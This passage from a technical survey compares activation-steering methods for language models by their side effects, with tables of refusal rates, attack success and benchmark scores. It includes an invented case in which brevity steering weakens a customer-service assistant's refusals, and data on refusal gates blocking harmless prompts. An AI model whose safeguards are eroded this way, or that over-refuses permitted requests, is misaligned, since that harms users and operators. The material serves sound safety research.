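| Vector cleaning | The harm has a direction separate from the intended effect | Examples of the harm (32 prompts of each kind for OPIUM) | None | Qwen2.5-32B (projection) | Removing the refusal direction undid at most a quarter of the average change in attack success |

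### Comparisons across families

No published study appears to compare gates, head selection and feature methods on the same models and tasks. Luo and colleagues come closest in their tests of SKOP, where they steered Llama-3.1-8B towards truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility. A judge model rated the last three from 1 to 4, and the behaviour score in the table is the average of those ratings. The general ability score is the average of four tests, which cover instruction-following, science, everyday events and mathematics.

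| Method | Type | Behaviour | Truthfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.83 | 46.1 | 60 |
| CAA | Plain steering | 2.46 | 76.8 | 20 |
| SADI | Meaning-dependent adjustment | 2.43 | 75.9 | 45 |
| DISCO-Q | Plain steering of attention queries | 2.61 | 66.1 | 27 |
| SKOP | DISCO-Q with cleaned vectors at risky heads | 2.60 | 65.9 | 55 |
| CAST | Prompt gate | 2.08 | 58.2 | 39 |
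| LoRA | Fine-tuning | 2.29 | 55.4 | 34 |

Two pairs of methods had nearly equal steering effects, so their side effects can be compared fairly. SADI steered about as strongly as CAA and kept 25 more points of general ability. SKOP steered about as strongly as DISCO-Q and kept about 29 more. CAST had a weaker effect than any of these and still lost 21 points. It would have lost nothing if its gate had stayed shut on exam questions, so the gate must have opened on many of them, perhaps because they look much like questions that test truthfulness.

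Luo and colleagues did not test token gates, SAE methods or head selection (they ran ITI on every head). They also chose each steering strength for the largest effect, regardless of damage, which penalises methods that work well at a lower strength.

Yang and colleagues tested SAE features, neuron selection and a learned token gate on two Gemma-2 models, but did not test CAST, SADI, head selection or vector cleaning.

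Figures from separate papers cannot fill these gaps. LocUS reduced toxic answers from 23.7% to 2.0% on Mistral-7B, and GAPS reduced them from 6.5% to 0.48% on Gemma-3 4B. Both methods removed about 92% of toxic answers, though GAPS's final rate was about a quarter of LocUS's. The prompts also differed, and Tallini and colleagues let perplexity double while Fereidouni and colleagues allowed a rise of only 5%.

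Scoring rules can also change a result even if the model stays the same. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports AxBench results that count only concepts with sufficiently fluent and relevant answers. Raising the required quality from 1.4 to 1.5 out of 2 cut the number of concepts from 45 to 32. One method's average improvement rose from 96% to 119% because the stricter rule dropped concepts that this method handled badly.

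### From a side effect to a remedy

1. **Identify the side effect.** Run the minimum test set with frozen settings, and record which behaviour changed, by how much and on which prompts.
2. **Trace it to a source.** Score the inputs that need steering separately from those that don't. Then repeat the tests with the vector reversed, and with several random directions of the same length.
3. **Choose a family that acts on that source.** The table below gives a starting point.
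4. **Test the result on unfamiliar prompts**, at the same intended effect as before.

| Test result | Likely source | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the damage falls on inputs that don't need steering | The operator steers too widely | A prompt gate, or a token gate if the need changes within an answer |
| Inputs that need steering suffer too; reversing the vector reverses the change; random directions do little | The vector contains something unwanted | Better-matched examples, then vector cleaning, head selection or feature selection |
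| The vector, its reverse and random directions all do damage, which climbs steeply beyond some strength | The shift is too large | A smaller α, or a strength that depends on the activation |

Two results support using reversed and random vectors in this way. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering with some vectors slightly raised Gemma-2 2B's MMLU score, and that reversing those vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the effect did not depend only on the vector's size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three SAE features together, and answers to unrelated tasks collapsed into placeholder text. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount did not cause this damage, so the content of the features mattered.

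These tests indicate a likely source but don't prove it. A large vector with unwanted content can show both patterns, and the operator may then need two remedies.

### An invented case: brevity and harmful requests

Suppose a shop steers its customer-service assistant towards brevity. The average answer falls from 180 words to 70, but attack success rises from 4% to 16%. The reversed vector lowers attack success to 2%, and random directions leave it near 4%, so the problem probably lies in the vector's content. The model explains itself at length when it refuses, so most refusals in the examples used to compute the vector were among the long answers. The difference of means therefore points away from refusal as well as length, which may explain the rise in attack success.

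The easiest fix is to build a new set of examples in which the short and long answers to each question both comply or both refuse. If that doesn't help enough, the operator has three other options.

**A topic gate** would apply steering only to questions about the shop's products. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 harmful requests concern products, such as which cleaners produce a toxic gas when mixed, and that the gate opens on 95% of those and 5% of the rest. The model is then steered on 320 harmful requests. If the attack success rates of 16% with steering and 4% without it hold for all topics, the model answers about 51 of these and 27 of the other 680, for an overall rate of 7.8%. The gate removes about two thirds of the increase caused by steering. It hardly helps with harmful questions about products, where the rate is still over 15%, and answers on other topics stay long.

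**Head selection** helps if some heads control length and others control refusal. To test this, the operator steers the chosen heads, raises α until answers again average 70 words, and does the same with several random sets of heads. The selection works if attack success is 8% with the chosen heads and 15% to 17% with the random ones. If attack success is about 15% with both, the selection doesn't work, possibly because the same heads affect length and refusal. Ranking heads by probe accuracy is especially risky here, since many heads may carry information about length without controlling it.

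**Vector cleaning** could start by projecting the refusal direction out of the steering vector. If that worked as well as in Li and colleagues' best results, it would undo a quarter of the increase in attack success, bringing the rate down to 13%. A direction learned for this vector, as in Li and Kasneci, might do much better. Neither method would work well if brevity itself weakens refusals, for example because a concise answer starts with the requested information.

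The operator can test this by asking the unsteered model to answer in about 70 words. If attack success also rises to 15% with the instruction, concise answers and compliance are linked in the model itself, and cleaning the vector may remove brevity along with the harm. If attack success stays at 4%, the operator can use the instruction instead of the vector.

### Testing on unfamiliar prompts

A gate can look precise when the harmless test prompts have little in common with the harmful ones. *PatchBench* avoids this by generating 29 variations on each of 50 harmful requests that a given model answered. Of each 29, 19 are still harmful, five are harmless prompts with the same structure, and five are harmless prompts with the same key words. The scores below are percentages.

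| Model | Steering | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless variations answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 |
| | Ungated | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 |
| | CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| Gemma-3 4B | None | 18.2 | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| | Ungated | 87.1 | 28.4 | 41.2 |
| | CAST | 58.5 | 76.8 | 57.9 |

CAST barely changed MMLU scores, but the models refused nearly a quarter or more of the harmless variations of harmful prompts. When Lee and colleagues used everyday instructions as the harmless prompts, CAST models refused only about 2% to 7% of them. On Llama, CAST more often blocked harmless prompts that shared a harmful prompt's structure, while on Gemma it more often blocked those that shared its key words, so an operator needs to test with both kinds.

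Lee and colleagues warn that CAST is highly sensitive to its settings, and that a flawed refusal vector can fail even when the gate opens correctly. The operator should therefore log both when the gate opens and what the model answers, to help tell whether a missed refusal came from the gate or the vector.

Testing a steered model in other languages can reveal damage that tests in English don't. Yang and colleagues built steering vectors from English examples and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With difference-of-means steering on Gemma-2 2B, the intended effect was the same as in English, at 0.31 points on a two-point scale. But relevance fell by 0.61 points, compared with 0.27 in English, and fluency fell by 0.58, compared with 0.26.

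Long prompts can also make the side effects of steering worse. Luo and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to put its answers in quotation marks while it searched a text for a hidden fact. With DISCO-Q, the model found the fact 99.5% of the time in texts of 1,000 tokens but only 72.6% of the time in texts of 16,000. At the longer length, it found the fact 88.2% of the time with SKOP and 97.8% without steering.

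### Tested and untested combinations

| Combination | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Prompt or token gate with neuron selection | Tested in GAPS, on models of up to 4B |
| Prompt classifier with a clamped SAE feature | Tested on Phi-3 Mini |
| Token gate with a vector built from SAE features | Tested in CFP and CLABS |
| Head selection with vector cleaning | Tested in LocUS and SKOP |
| Head selection with meaning-dependent adjustment | Tested in SADI and IDEEA |
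| Steering with an instruction in the prompt | Tested in *Steer Like the LLM* |
| Prompt gate with a cleaned vector | Plausible, apparently untested |
| Token gate with head selection | Plausible, apparently untested |

Testing a combination doesn't always show what each part contributes. Eshraghi and colleagues built their vector from the SAE features whose average values differed most between target texts and neutral ones. They expected such a vector to affect fewer unrelated properties than a difference of means. But they used the same vector with every gate they compared, so they didn't test whether it had that advantage.

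A prompt gate should combine well with a cleaned vector because the gate reduces how often the model is steered and cleaning reduces the harm when it is. In the brevity case, the gate leaves 3.8 points of the 12-point increase in attack success. If cleaning halved the remaining increase, attack success would be 5.9%. This estimate is too low if cleaning works worst on the requests that open the gate.

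Parts of a mitigation that are harmless separately can also cause damage when combined. The model could still do the unrelated tasks when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed any one of their three features alone at the same strength. Gurgurov and colleagues had to retrain their gates together because each gate changed the activations that the others received. The safest approach is therefore to add one part at a time, readjust the strength to restore the intended effect, and keep the part only if side effects fall.

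### Prompting, fine-tuning or no steering

AxBench set the starting point for comparisons with prompting in 2025, when a plain instruction beat every steering method in its tests. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, report a method that does better. FLAS trains a small network u that reads a written description c of the concept and moves the activation in N steps:

next h = h + (T / N) u(h, t, c)

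Here t measures how far the process has gone, and T sets the strength. If u always gave the same vector, this would be ordinary steering with α = T. Because u depends on the current activation, the path can curve and differ from token to token. On Gemma-2 2B, using one step instead of three lowered the score from 1.015 to 0.837.

The first two columns below give AxBench scores out of 2, as Jin and colleagues list them. The last two give the improvement over the unsteered model on the same scale, from separate tests by Yang and colleagues. PSR, the method from *Steer Like the LLM*, learns a direction and a strength for each token.

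| Method | AxBench, 2B | AxBench, 9B | Yang and colleagues, 2B | Yang and colleagues, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.844 | 1.028 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.798 | 0.690 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.219 | 0.346 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.074 | 0.079 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 | 0.615 | 0.854 |
| PSR at all layers | – | – | 0.947 | 1.180 |

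FLAS also outscored prompting on concepts absent from its training, by 1.015 to 0.762 on the 2B model and 1.113 to 1.091 on the 9B model. The 9B lead of 0.022 may be noise, since the 95% confidence interval for the 2B score was about ±0.05.

Yang and colleagues found FLAS weaker than prompting, possibly because they trained it on 500 concepts instead of 16,000. In Jin and colleagues' tests, FLAS needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to overtake prompting. On the 2B model, FLAS kept only 43% of its improvement in other languages, while prompting kept all of its own.

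PSR beat prompting on both models with 144 examples per concept. With 24 examples, PSR's improvement on the 9B model was 0.914, compared with 1.062 for prompting, so the better choice can depend on how much data the operator has.

AxBench is a narrow test of side effects because it checks only fluency and relevance. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that AxBench's concepts come from SAE features and are often very specific, and that its prompts are not designed to test those concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge model gave a concept score of zero to some answers that clearly contained the concept.

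On a wider set of eleven side-effect measures, PSR's scores fell by an average of 11% to 12% of each measure's range. With equal weights on the measures, no method had a better balance of effect and side effects than prompting. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings to check whether this result depended on equal weights. Prompting remained unbeaten in over 99% of them when all weightings were equally likely, and in 89% to 92% when a few measures carried most of the weight. An operator who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore still find a steering method that does better.

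Automatic feature selection has also compared poorly with instructions. Goodfire's Auto Steer is a tool that chooses SAE features from a written request. In an early 2025 test on two Llama models, it generally changed behaviour no more than an instruction did. It also lowered coherence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, while the instruction did not. Using both had the strongest effect on behaviour but did not avoid the loss of coherence. The test covered only ten goals with 30 prompts each, and the tool has changed since.

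Steering remains useful when instructions fail, as they did for Zeng and colleagues when the user's request conflicted with the system prompt. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily have fewer side effects than steering, since LoRA lowered general ability by 25 points in the tests by Luo and colleagues.

An operator should leave the model unsteered if an instruction achieves the same effect with less damage, or if no steering strength passes the side-effect tests. *How Far Can You Steer?* found that the second case is common under strict limits. The decision also depends on how serious each problem is. The shop in the brevity case, for example, can tolerate long answers more easily than 120 extra harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests.
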